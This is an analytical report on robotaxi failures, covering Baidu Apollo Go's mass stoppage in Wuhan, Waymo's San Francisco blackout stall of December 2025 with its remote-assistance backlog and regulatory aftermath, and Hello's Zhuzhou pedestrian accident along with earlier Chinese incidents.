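The average failure rate does not show the risk of a mass stoppage. Over those 100,000 hours, the company would record about 49,500 separate breakdowns and one mass stoppage of 500 cars, for a total of 50,000. A fleet with no shared cause of failure would have the same total, so a regulator who looked only at failures per hour or per kilometre could not tell the two fleets apart until one of them stopped. If the company improved its cars enough to halve the independent failures but left the shared cause alone, the whole fleet would still stop once in 11 years.

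If the fleet doubles, the shared fault strands twice as many cars but happens no more often. The effect of expanding to other cities depends on whether they share servers. If each system fails once in 11 years, ten cities with separate servers would see a stoppage somewhere about once a year, while ten cities on one national platform would all stop together once in 11 years.

Apollo Go's own record is weak evidence of how often outages this large happen. The company had offered driverless rides in Wuhan for about three years and eight months before the outage, with one known event of this size. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from once in eight months to once in 140 years.

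### Whether stopping in the lane was safe

The industry insider quoted by The Paper defended the stops as a deliberate safety measure, and pointed out that Waymo's cars had done the same in San Francisco. The argument has merit, because a car with an unexplained fault may misjudge the traffic around it. If it does, each further second of driving adds risk, and changing lanes adds more than braking does. A stationary car with flashing hazard lights is at least predictable to other drivers.

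Pulling over can cause harm. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, then dragged her about six metres while trying to move to the side of the road. A rule that cars must always clear the lane would have required that manoeuvre.

The insider added that San Francisco requires this strategy of Level 4 cars. But a requirement to reach a minimal risk condition doesn't oblige a car to stop on the spot, and whether it should stop in its lane depends on the fault. A car whose cameras or computer have failed may have no better option, but one that has only lost contact with a server can still detect its surroundings, steer and brake, so it could drive on to a safer place. Under the most likely explanations for the Wuhan outage, then, the cars stopped in fast lanes because of a design choice that Baidu could have made differently. Tech Brew notes that robotaxis generally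 pull over when something goes wrong and that it was unclear why these did not.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith attributes the problem to how "minimal risk condition" is defined in SAE J3016, the international standard behind the levels of automation. The standard sets no minimum requirements for the term, so a company can apply it to almost any stop, including one in the fast lane of an expressway. When he wrote about Waymo, Smith had been pushing for such requirements for four years.

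Smith classifies a car by what it does while it waits for remote help. If it keeps moving safely or reaches a genuine minimal risk condition, it is Level 4. If it pauses in an active lane in a way that a human driver would not, Smith says Level 3 is arguably the better label. The label matters because a company whose cars wait in traffic for a remote assistant is relying on a human backup, as at Level 3, and no one can help the cars when the link fails.

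The comparison with a human driver is a partial reply to the insider's defence. Under Smith's test, a robotaxi may stop in a live lane if its engine dies, as a person would. But a person whose phone loses its signal keeps driving. By the same test, a car that stopped in the middle of the Third Ring Road only because it had lost its connection to a server would fall below Level 4, regardless of the level stated on its permit.

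A minimum standard for where a car stops would still be difficult to write. A rule requiring cars to stop "out of the traffic lane" could be impossible to follow on an elevated road, much of which may have no hard shoulder. "As a human driver would" is more flexible but leaves a lot to dispute after an accident. The most workable rule would probably depend on what the car can still do. A car that could still detect its surroundings and steer would have to leave the traffic lane wherever the road allowed it, and only a car that had lost those abilities could stop where it was.

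*우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026), in the Korean newspaper Etnews, reports an argument by the Chinese technology site 36Kr and local media that a safe stop can be right for one car and still endanger a city's traffic when dozens stop together. Feng cites a 2019 simulation by the physicist Peter Yunker's team at Georgia Tech, in which stopping a random 20% of cars at rush hour froze a city and stopping 10% was enough to block ambulances. A hundred cars are a far smaller share of Wuhan's traffic, but a few dozen can still do a lot of damage on a road that is already slow. Feng points out that the stopped cars need not be spread evenly, and that traffic on the Third Ring Road already moves at only 11.3 kilometres an hour in the evening peak.

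### What the test rules required

Chinese test rules focused much more on broken sensors than on lost connections. One example is Beijing's draft standard for closed-site tests of passenger cars, *智能网联汽车封闭试验场地测试技术规范* (2025). It did not apply in Wuhan, but it shows what officials in another leading robotaxi city thought driverless cars should be tested for.

In the draft's fault tests, the car drives along a straight road at 30 and then 60 kilometres an hour while the company triggers a failure in the cameras, radar, lidar, electronic controls or power supply. A driverless car passes if its backup systems bring it to a stable stop without hitting anything, and it does not have to leave its lane.

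A separate test covers the minimal risk strategy. Testers place traffic cones across every lane, and the car passes if it doesn't hit them and signals that it has left its operating conditions. It may signal after stopping in front of the cones, so it can pass by stopping in its lane.

The draft also tests communication between the car and the cloud, but only for security. Testers check the encryption, the key length and the protection against altered data, without cutting the connection. In another test, the car must stop in the rightmost lane, with its indicator on within three seconds, but a remote operator gives the order, so the connection must be working. A car could pass every test in the draft and still stop in the fast lane whenever its server stopped responding.

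No test involves a fleet. Each car has to pass every scenario three times, and when a company brings more than five cars, the testers sample 20% of them. Sampling is a sound way to check that the cars are alike, but when cars are alike, a single fault can stop many of them at once, which is called a common-mode failure.

Shanghai's draft went further by requiring a backup control link and the ability to change lanes in minimal risk mode. Drafters finished a mandatory national standard in June 2026. It requires the car to handle lost communication or failed remote assistance with its own systems, according to 王 (2026), in *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑*.

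### Alternatives to stopping where they were

A car that has lost its link but can still drive has several better options than stopping immediately, though each involves some driving without supervision.

When a car loses its remote link, the gentlest option for the passenger is to finish the trip. The route and map are normally on board already, so the car could drop its passenger at the destination and then park. But for perhaps 20 minutes nobody could watch the car, or help if it met a roadworks crew or a police officer waving it down. That conflicts with rules that require constant monitoring. Finishing the trip would also be a bad choice if a corrupted update had caused the link to fail, since the same update might have damaged the driving software.

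Pulling over takes seconds instead of minutes and exposes the passenger to much less of that risk. The car needs a gap in the traffic and somewhere to stop. On an ordinary street this is usually easy, though the car may end up in a bus or cycle lane. On a viaduct without a shoulder, it may have to stop in the right-hand lane, which is still open to traffic.

On an expressway, the car could instead continue to the next exit. An exit two kilometres away is a two-minute drive at 60 kilometres an hour. This would probably have been the best response for the cars on Wuhan's ring roads, provided that their sensors worked. But cars that follow the same rule will head for the same exits, and one that stops on a single-lane ramp blocks everybody behind it. The map would need to mark stopping places beyond the ramps, and the cars would have to spread out among them without a server to coordinate them.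 They could mostly achieve this if each car chose a place at random from a list.

Each car could wait for a random period before stopping, much as computers on a busy network wait for random intervals before they try again. If 100 cars spread their stops evenly over 30 minutes and the link returns after ten, only about 33 of them will have stopped. If the link stays down for two hours, all 100 will stop, but the crews won't get every call at once. However, the last cars would drive for half an hour without supervision.

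These options combine well. A car that has lost its link but has working sensors could leave the expressway, pull over at a randomly chosen place and let the passenger out. A car with a sensor fault could stop as soon as it safely can. The choice is harder when the software detects something wrong but cannot identify it. Stopping early, even in the lane, may still be right in that case.

### Limiting how many cars stop

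Better stopping behaviour makes a mass failure less dangerous. Other measures make it smaller or rarer, and they come with costs of their own.

Feng's main proposal is to divide the fleet so that no single fault can reach every car, as engineers divide a power grid into sections. In the illustrative fleet, splitting the 500 cars into five groups with separate servers would limit a stoppage to 100 cars. If each server failed as often as the original, the city would see a stoppage about every 2.3 years instead of every 11. That is probably still an improvement, because rescue crews can cope with several small failures far better than with one large one. It works only if the groups are truly separate, since a bad update sent to all five servers at the same time could still stop the whole fleet.

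Staged updates deal with that weakness. The company sends a change to a few cars or one server, then waits before sending it to the rest. This also delays urgent safety fixes, so the company needs a way to speed them up, but a rushed fix carries the same risk that staging is meant to prevent.

A second data connection helps against some faults. Smith wondered whether Waymo had links through several mobile networks and a non-cellular alternative, and the same question applies to Baidu. If the servers caused the Wuhan outage, though, a second connection would not have helped, because it would have led to the same failed servers. An analyst who spoke to Wang said companies need to review redundancy in the cars, the back-end platform and the communication links together.

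Companies also need to plan for recovery. Smith has seen them handle requests for remote help badly when requests outnumber available staff, and warns that poor queuing can make delays grow longer and longer. With 100 stopped cars, a first-come, first-served list might put an empty car on a side street ahead of a car carrying a family in a fast lane. To rank the cars by danger instead, the company has to store their last known positions somewhere it can still reach during the outage.

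Companies can also rehearse the failure. On a closed road, engineers can cut the link to a few moving cars and see where they stop. They can then disconnect one group of servers on a quiet night, with staff in the cars, and time how long it takes to get all the cars moving again. Baidu has not disclosed whether it had run such tests in Wuhan before 31 March.

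## Waymo's San Francisco stoppage of December 2025

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a little over three months before the Wuhan outage, a power cut left Waymo robotaxis stopped at dark traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its cars could still detect their surroundings and drive, but many were waiting for answers from remote staff, who had more requests than they could handle. Much more is known about this stoppage than about Wuhan's because California's regulators questioned Waymo in public proceedings.

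### From the substation fire to the return of service

The power cut came from a fire at a substation of Pacific Gas and Electric, the local utility. It blacked out roughly a third of the city and affected about 130,000 residents, according to Reuters' *Waymo vows to improve emergency response protocols after San Francisco power outage* (2025). A third of San Francisco's population would be nearer 270,000, so the 130,000 probably counts customer accounts, each of which may cover a whole household or business. There seems to be no official count of the dark traffic signals, but eWeek's *Waymo to Update Robotaxi Software After SF Blackout Exposes Navigation Gaps* (2025) refers to hundreds. Waymo's figure of more than 7,000 is the number of times its cars crossed a dark signal, so it counts the same junction many times.

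Waymo (2026) gave the timeline in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid passenger services. Its cars encountered dark traffic signals from about noon and at first handled them with little trouble. At around 3 p.m. the company began calling cars back because its own facilities had lost power. Requests for remote help rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and some cars began to wait at junctions. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service and quickly sent its cars to the depot or parking places. It resumed rides the next day, except in the few areas that still had no power.

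*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which also covers the city's fire, police and emergency management departments, describes trouble well before 5 p.m. Firefighters who reached the substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic so that further units could get in. An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. encountered a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. At another fire, near Grant Avenue, a Waymo car blocked one of the responding units. The city had messaged robotaxi companies at 5:32 p.m. to avoid that area, and 21 minutes later a dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo.

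SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven, a Waymo car blocked a public transport vehicle, one of which was delayed by 41 minutes. The true numbers are probably higher, because city staff had more urgent work than filing reports. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually contacted Waymo's executives and reached them almost immediately, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

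Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. A suspension stops new bookings but leaves the cars on the road. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, told the city's supervisors that the company did not immediately cancel trips in progress because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. Empty cars also had to drive somewhere to park, often through the same dark junctions, and could get stuck on the way.

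Waymo counted 829 cars that spent some time in the blackout area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops, an average of about two per car. California counts a stop when a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistook the stops for cars and reported more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

Waymo pointed out that some of these stops had ordinary causes such as congestion. More than 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. In the remaining cases, at least 63 according to SFCTA, someone had to retrieve the car, although some of those cars had parked out of traffic. Waymo has not disclosed how long the stops lasted, and the total counts a two-minute blockage of a junction the same as an hour-long one.

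### Why the cars waited at dark signals

Waymo's cars are meant to treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and then takes its turn to cross. On 20 December, the on-board system did this without help in most cases. In others, the car first sent a confirmation request to a remote assistant, who checked that it was safe and appropriate to go. The car stays where it is until someone answers, which normally happens quickly.

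The checks are meant to keep a car from mistaking a working red light for a dead one and driving into cross traffic. A signal can look dark when glare or a lorry hides the lamp. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the blackout, describes the checks as a precaution from the early days of the service that had worked well in smaller outages.

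A car waiting for an answer blocks the front of a lane, at a junction where other drivers are already taking turns without working traffic lights. Nobody notices a five-second wait, but a ten-minute wait holds up everyone behind the car. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

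Waymo has not fully explained why requests surged at about 5 p.m., even though some lights had been out since noon. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, told the supervisors that the scale of the blackout that evening and the system's caution at fully dark signals had together caused the problem. The sun also set shortly before 5 p.m. that day. An unlit signal is presumably harder for a camera to recognise in the dark, which would have made each crossing more likely to produce a request.

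Poor connections may have added to the delays. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the blackout also knocked out cellular networks, and described lost contact with remote staff as part of the danger. Waymo didn't mention a network problem in its filing. A weak signal could slow the video that a remote assistant needs, lengthening each check. But a general loss of contact is hard to reconcile with Waymo's account, in which requests kept arriving and staff answered them late.

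The number of remote staff mattered more. The Voice of San Francisco reported after a city hearing on 2 March that Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. It is unclear whether all 70 work at the same time, and they presumably serve other cities too. If all of them had attended only to the 829 cars in the blackout area, each would have had about 12. China's limit of three cars per operator applies to operators who monitor their cars throughout the trip, while Waymo's assistants mainly answer queries from the cars. Waymo's arrangement is efficient as long as few cars send queries at the same time.

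Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. He is right that the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do and that the company reacted late. But a rule that holds a car at the front of a lane until somebody answers is also a software decision, and Waymo has since changed both the software and its emergency procedures.

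### How the backlog grew and why it levelled off

A modest shortage of staff can strand a lot of cars. If, to use invented numbers, cars send 100 requests a minute and staff can clear 80, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After two minutes, 40 cars are waiting, and a new request has to wait 40 ÷ 80 minutes, or 30 seconds, for staff to clear them. After eight minutes, 160 cars are waiting and the delay for a new request is two minutes, long enough for California to count it as a stop.

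If requests kept arriving at that rate, 1,200 cars would be waiting after an hour, more than Waymo had in the area. In practice the backlog levels off, because a waiting car sends no new request. Suppose the 100 requests a minute come from 500 cars, each of which sends one for every five minutes of driving. When W cars are waiting, only 500 − W are driving, and they send (500 − W) ÷ 5 requests a minute. The backlog stops growing when that number falls to 80, which happens when W = 100. From then on about 100 cars are standing at junctions at any moment, each for 100 ÷ 80 = 1.25 minutes. (The effect starts at once, so the number waiting after two minutes would really be about 33 and not 40.)

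The backlog settles at a level that depends heavily on the size of the fleet. With the same staff and the same junctions, 250 cars would send 50 requests a minute and cause no lasting backlog. With 1,000 cars, 600 would be waiting at any moment, six times as many as with 500 cars, and each would wait seven and a half minutes. The checks probably caused no trouble in earlier blackouts because Waymo had fewer cars and the outages were smaller.

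Overload becomes more frequent as a company adds cars without adding staff, because smaller and more common disruptions can then cause it. Shared faults do not happen more often in a larger fleet.

Backlogs on real streets can be worse than the formula predicts. Writing for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, Smith noted that some robotaxis in that Saturday's images were blocking others. Staff may then have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as a separate case. An assistant who answers requests in order of arrival could spend time on a car that cannot move while the car blocking it is still waiting for help. Blocked cars may also send requests, and the backlog would then settle at a higher level.

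In the example, a quarter more staff would be enough to keep up with 500 cars, as would cutting each car's requests by a fifth. Halving the requests would leave plenty of spare capacity, but if the fleet then grew to 1,000 cars, about 200 would be waiting again.

### What Waymo disclosed and changed

Within three days, Waymo explained how the stoppage happened, but it took longer to release figures. At a hearing on 9 January, its lawyer Jack Stoddard told the commission that the number of stops and the timeline were confidential. The judge, Robert Mason, asked how that could be, according to the transcript, CPUC's *Prehearing Conference* (2026). Stoddard cited trade secrets, which drew sceptical chuckles from some of the audience, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Three weeks later, Waymo published the number of stops and the timeline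 but reserved the right to keep such data confidential in future.

At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption but still would not say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote operators it had relative to its fleet, or when it would increase its capacity to respond. Outsiders would need this information to estimate how large a blackout the company can now handle.

Waymo's first technical change was a fleet-wide update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. By the end of January, staff could also mark an area as blacked out. This removes much of the ambiguity behind the checks, since a dark signal in an area without power is almost certainly switched off. Some risk remains at the edge of the area and during repairs, because one junction may have working lights and the next may not.

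Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. On 20 December about 55 minutes passed between the surge and the suspension, so an earlier warning could have kept many cars from getting stuck. In March the company reported more training for its emergency hotline staff and a triage system for deciding which problems to handle first. Triage could address Smith's point about blocked robotaxis, depending on how it ranks the cars.

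### What California and the city asked for

Two state agencies supervise robotaxis in California. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where driverless cars may use the roads, and the CPUC sets conditions for carrying passengers. San Francisco has no authority over either matter, so the city made its case in filings and hearings.

SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. It also wanted data on the number, length and location of stops, which companies report to the CPUC in confidence. The city had reason to distrust voluntary arrangements. On 8 June 2025, its dispatchers had called Waymo's hotline five times without an effective response, and the company addressed the problem only after a text from the mayor.

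Missy Cummings, a robotics expert at George Mason University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the stoppage showed a need to regulate how companies use remote staff. California was already working on such rules, and on 28 April its DMV announced training and licensing standards for remote assistants in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). When emergency officials close off an area, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The DMV may also restrict a company's fleet size or where its cars drive; previously it could only suspend or revoke the permit.

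These rules would have helped on 20 December, but the DMV did not write them in response to the blackout. It had issued the first draft in August 2024, and part of the package implements a state law from that year. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) uses the blackout to illustrate one of the rules, which requires companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds from July.

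Regulators who relied on the reports now required by the DMV would see very little of a backlog like the one during the 20 December blackout. Companies must report every "immobilization", including whether several of their cars were immobile at the same time, but the term covers only stops in an active lane after which somebody has to retrieve the car or drive it. Over 96% of Waymo's stops ended when the car drove on by itself, so no more than about 64 of the 1,593 would have qualified.

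In May 2026 the CPUC asked Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. In August it approved the company's expansion into more parts of the state (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). San Diego's transit agency had objected that Waymo cars might block its buses and trolleys, citing the San Francisco blackout as an example. Commission staff ruled that the objection fell outside their review and that safe operation on the road was a matter for the DMV. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a commissioner's proposal from September, covers exemptions, permits, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but has no section on stoppages or emergency plans. The city's main request was therefore still open nine months after the blackout.

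### Whether later incidents tested the fix

Waymo's update does not seem to have faced a blackout of similar size since, and the company does not appear to have issued a recall over dark traffic signals. Its problems in San Francisco later in 2026 had other causes.

On 4 July, more than 30 Waymo cars became stuck in the only parking area for the city's fireworks show, and immobile cars in travel lanes trapped public shuttles, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026). Some of the Waymo cars ran out of charge, according to Popa's *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (2026). Crowds and heavy traffic caused this jam, so information about power cuts would not have helped. Waymo had promised to handle emergencies and large disruptions better, but it handled this one poorly. Mayor Lurie afterwards asked the state to make companies prove that their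 cars can cope with large events before deploying them.

In November Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). In the same month the DMV barred the company from California's freeways because its cars had repeatedly driven into construction zones. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) dates the restriction to 11 November. Waymo then stopped using freeways in all its markets, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). The ban shows that the DMV is willing to bar Waymo from one kind of road without closing the whole service, though it has little to do with remote backlogs.

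### Comparison with Wuhan

The power cut triggered the San Francisco stoppage. Hundreds of cars encountered dark traffic lights, and Waymo's confirmation rule and limited staff turned this into a traffic jam. No comparable event outside Baidu's system is known from Wuhan, where the police blamed a system failure. Dark traffic lights could not have stopped the cars on Wuhan's ring roads, which have no traffic lights.

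The two figures are not directly comparable, because Wuhan's figure of at least 100 counts affected cars, while Waymo's 1,593 includes every wait of two minutes or more. If most of the Wuhan cars needed somebody to move them, the closest San Francisco equivalent is the roughly 63 cars that people had to retrieve. By that measure, Wuhan's stoppage was probably larger.

The Wuhan outage was also much more dangerous for passengers. Waymo's documented problems were mostly at city junctions, where traffic was slow and riders could usually step out onto a pavement. Waymo advises riders to stay seated and belted but lets them leave, and its support staff contact them when the software detects an interrupted trip. It told Fortune that most active trips had finished before the cars parked or returned to a depot, though it has not published the number of riders in stopped cars. In Wuhan, some passengers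 were stuck in live lanes of elevated roads, and other vehicles collided with stopped cars. San Francisco mentioned no collisions in its filing. The worst recorded harm there was to people outside the cars, above all whoever was waiting for the ambulance.

Whatever caused the Wuhan outage, both companies had too little help available when many cars stopped at once. Apollo Go's passengers could not reach customer service, and San Francisco's dispatchers could not reach Waymo. Police officers and firefighters in both cities had to deal with the robotaxis.

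Waymo disclosed far more than Baidu, partly because a judge questioned it in an open hearing, with the city and the taxi drivers' representatives present. Waymo released its numbers only after that questioning. There is no sign that Baidu has faced anything similar in public.

The regulators' responses differed just as much. California let Waymo keep operating after the blackout, asked questions and approved its expansion eight months later. China halted new robotaxi licences nationwide, including for companies whose cars had not stopped. California's approach was easier on the industry and produced more public information, but it let Waymo expand before anyone outside the company could check that the backlog would not recur.

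Baidu has not said what caused the Wuhan outage, which limits the comparison. The stops may have looked the same from the street, as the industry insider who told The Paper that Waymo's cars had done the same thing suggested. But if the Wuhan cars lost their connection or their servers, Waymo's remedies would have done little, because remote staff could not have reached the cars.

Apollo Go's cars might instead have been waiting for approvals from an overloaded operations centre, in which case the two stoppages would have had similar causes. The Wuhan car that kept stopping and restarting is equally consistent with this explanation and with an unstable link. Something would still have had to trigger help requests from a large number of cars at about 8:45 p.m. Baidu's request logs could show which explanation is right, because in a backlog like San Francisco's, requests would rise before waiting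 times lengthened.

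## The Hello robotaxi accident in Zhuzhou and earlier Chinese incidents

On 6 December 2025, almost four months before the Wuhan outage, a robotaxi hit two people in Zhuzhou, Hunan province. The car belonged to Hello, a Shanghai company best known for shared bicycles. Police officers and bystanders had to lift it to free one of the victims. An industry insider quoted in Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025) thought the accident might be the first known robotaxi accident in China to cause serious injury.

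### Hello's trial and its cars

Hello entered the robotaxi business in June 2025, when it formed a company called Shanghai Zaofu with the payments group Ant and the battery maker CATL. The partners committed more than 3 billion yuan. Zhou and Lin report in *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger* that trial rides in Zhuzhou began only two months later.

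The trial was small. Zhang's *Robotaxi of Ant-Backed Hellobike Hits Two Pedestrians in China's Zhuzhou* reported that 20 to 30 cars were in daily use. Hello's local head said drivers in a remote operations centre could take over at any time. No published account mentions a safety operator inside the cars.

By August, Hello's robotaxis had covered more than 70,000 kilometres without an accident, according to Zhang. That distance is too short to establish a low accident rate. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as one accident every 23,000 kilometres, or about one every two years for a person who drives 12,000 kilometres a year.

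The cars probably came from Baidu. Caixin reported that Hello had bought a batch of Baidu robotaxis, and a person familiar with the matter told The Wire China the same. Caixin also reported that the car in the accident closely resembled Apollo Go's sixth-generation model. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1538* (2026) lists Baidu as an alleged developer of the system and names the model as the Apollo RT6. Baidu did not comment. Hello's own model, the HR1, was not involved.

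It is less clear who was responsible for the software and maps by December. Zhou and Lin reported that Hello had considered buying Baidu's high-precision maps but had not, and a former employee told them that the team relied heavily on off-the-shelf technology. A Baidu car with another company's maps and remote staff could perform quite differently from the same car in Apollo Go's fleet. The Wire China's source similarly argued that Hello had bought the vehicles without the data, experience and supporting infrastructure to run them safely.

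### The collision of 28 November

Eight days before the accident, a passenger in Zhuzhou reported that her Hello robotaxi had struck another vehicle and driven on for about 200 metres to her destination. She noticed no sign that anyone had taken over remotely, but customer service later told her that a safety operator had intervened. Sun writes in *A Cornered Beast* that the collision caved in a door and that the car neither braked hard nor pulled over.

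Chinese traffic rules require a driver to stop immediately after a collision and preserve the scene. A car travelling at 30 kilometres an hour takes 24 seconds to cover 200 metres, long enough for a remote operator to see the damage and order a stop. An operator may have let the car continue or acted too late. If no operator intervened, the software may have failed to recognise a collision that dented a door. Hello has not published the car's records, which would show what happened.

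A similar case occurred in Beijing on 1 June 2026, when a robotaxi run by Pony.ai, one of Baidu's main rivals, braked suddenly while changing lanes and the car behind ran into it. The robotaxi then drove away. Traffic police held it fully responsible for the collision, 凤凰网科技 reported. Pony.ai said that its remote safety operator had known about the collision at once, the car had stopped in a safe area, and ground staff had gone there and called the police. This explanation is reasonable if the car moved only a short way, but when it left, the other driver had nobody to ask for details. China still lacked a clear rule on whether a driverless car should wait at the scene or move on.

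### The accident of 6 December

Zhuzhou's traffic police received an emergency call at around 10 a.m., according to Zhang. Videos show a Hello car numbered 3009 stopped near a crossing, with one person underneath. *China's first major robotaxi crash leaves two pedestrians in intensive care* (Ngo, 2025) reported that this person was wearing a helmet and bleeding from the face. The helmet suggests the person had been riding an electric bike or scooter, though the reports describe both victims as pedestrians. The hospital confirmed to local media that both were in intensive care. Later accounts do not say how well they recovered.

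Accounts differ on exactly where the accident happened, which matters for deciding fault. Local authorities said the car was heading south and had just passed a pedestrian crossing, according to Ngo. The Wire China places the victims at the crossing, and Sun reports that they were crossing normally. The car had to give way if the victims were on the crossing, but if they were a few metres beyond it, Hello could argue that they shared the blame.

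Press reports give two explanations for the accident. The Wire China's source said that street cleaning had left the road wet and slick and the car could not stop in time. Residents also told Zhou and Lin about days of heavy street-sprinkling. Sun wrote that the car suddenly left its path. Both accounts could describe the same event, since a skidding car can leave its lane. But Sun also dates the accident to June 2025, before the trial had begun, so Sun's article is a weak source for such details.

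Even a slick road would not excuse the accident. Nobody has published the car's speed, but at 40 kilometres an hour, with typical tyre grip, it would need about 9 metres to stop on dry asphalt and about 16 on a slick surface. At 30 kilometres an hour, it could stop on the slick surface in about 9 metres. A careful human driver slows down on a wet street, particularly near a crossing. An automated driving system should do the same, or not drive at all if its operating conditions exclude such surfaces.

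A supplier told Sun that Hello had saved money by fitting too few sensors to the underside of its robotaxis. This claim is hard to apply to the accident, because a car bought from Baidu would presumably have come with Baidu's sensors. Sensors under the car also would not have helped it avoid two people in front of it, though they might have helped it detect afterwards that someone was trapped.

A remote operator probably could not have prevented the impact. If the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react and the video is delayed by a third of a second, a car at 40 kilometres an hour travels about 20 metres before the operator's command reaches it.

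### Liability and the suspension

Police collected evidence from Hello and commissioned technical tests of the vehicle, according to the AI Incident Database. The police do not seem to have published the results or a finding of fault. Hello told callers that it was cooperating with the investigation, but had not publicly addressed the accident when The Wire China asked about it.

You Yunting, a lawyer at Shanghai DeBund, told Zhou and Lin that responsibility would depend on what the police found. If the police blamed the car, the operating platform would be liable. A technology supplier could also face claims if it had knowingly provided a defective system, but proving that requires internal data that outsiders rarely obtain. He Huan of Beijing Lantai Law Firm, whom Zhang cites, thought Hello would have to bear civil liability first, whether the cause was a system failure, a misjudgement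 by the algorithm or poor management. The victims could then claim without first working out whether Hello or Baidu had made the mistake.

Zhang also mentions a requirement for at least 5 million yuan of liability insurance per vehicle. That figure comes from the national pilot programme of November 2023, which required a safety operator in the driver's seat. Hello's trial does not appear to have had one, so it probably ran under local permits, and its insurance terms may have differed.

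Rides in Zhuzhou stopped after the accident. Hello's customer service said the company had suspended them itself, while The Wire China attributed the suspension to the authorities. FintecDaily reported that an employee of the city's 12345 public hotline confirmed the suspension and said there was no date for the service's return. Hello also stopped taking bookings in Liyang, in Jiangsu province. Zhuzhou's officials have no authority there, so Hello either made that decision itself or acted on a request from someone else.

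*哈啰Robotaxi再获1亿美元融资，投后估值近30亿美元，两轮出行巨头能否在自动驾驶赛道突围？* (赵, 2026) reported that Zhuzhou halted all driverless vehicles, while other accounts mention only Hello's. If 赵 is right, the city responded to one company's accident by suspending every company's driverless vehicles, much as the national government would halt new licences for all companies in April.

According to Sun, Hello's Zhuzhou service had still not resumed in May 2026. The company nonetheless began mass production of the HR1 in July and planned to deploy the first cars in Guangzhou and Shenzhen, The Paper reported. Chen Liteng (陈礼腾), an analyst, told 赵 that the accident had damaged regulators' trust and that cities would be more cautious about approving Hello's trials. Investors seem to have been less concerned. In September, Hello raised about $100 million at a valuation close to $3 billion in a round led by a Shanghai state fund.

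### Apollo Go's troubles in Wuhan in 2024

Apollo Go had a much milder collision in Wuhan on 7 July 2024. A car waiting at the junction of Yingwu Avenue and Guobo Avenue moved off when the light turned green and bumped into a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. Baidu called it a "slight contact" in a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database and said the pedestrian was in hospital for observation. The Wire China later reported minor injuries.

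Baidu told Yicai that the pedestrian had suddenly run across the road (Liu, 2024, *Baidu RoboTaxi Bumps Into Jaywalker*). ABC News' *A driverless car hits a person crossing against the light in China* noted that most social media comments supported the company. But people often cross on red in large cities, so a robotaxi must be able to deal with them even when it has a green light. An expert quoted by Yicai suggested that the technology might have limits when others break the rules. Caixin's *Baidu Robotaxi Accident Shines Spotlight on Safety of Unmanned Cars* (2024) described the collision as a test of Baidu's claim that self-driving would greatly reduce accidents. One minor collision is little evidence for or against that claim, which depends on accident rates over many millions of kilometres.

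FintecDaily reports that several Apollo Go cars also stalled on the street that month, causing a traffic jam, and that the company suspended operations in August because of a map fault. The article appeared two years later and gives no locations, numbers or durations, so both reports need confirmation. If they are accurate, both problems had occurred in Wuhan before the 2026 outage. The map fault would be a precedent for one possible cause of that outage, a corrupted map sent to the whole fleet, although a company that suspends its service deliberately can choose where the cars stop.

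In August 2025, an Apollo Go car carrying a passenger fell into a construction pit in Chongqing. Residents used a ladder to get her out unharmed, according to The Exchange Asia's *Baidu Robotaxi Plunges Into Construction Site In China, Sparking Safety Concerns*. A shop owner said the site had barriers and warning signs. As in Zhuzhou, the car apparently failed to avoid a hazard directly ahead, but in Chongqing only the passenger was at risk.

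### When a car should stop and when it should move

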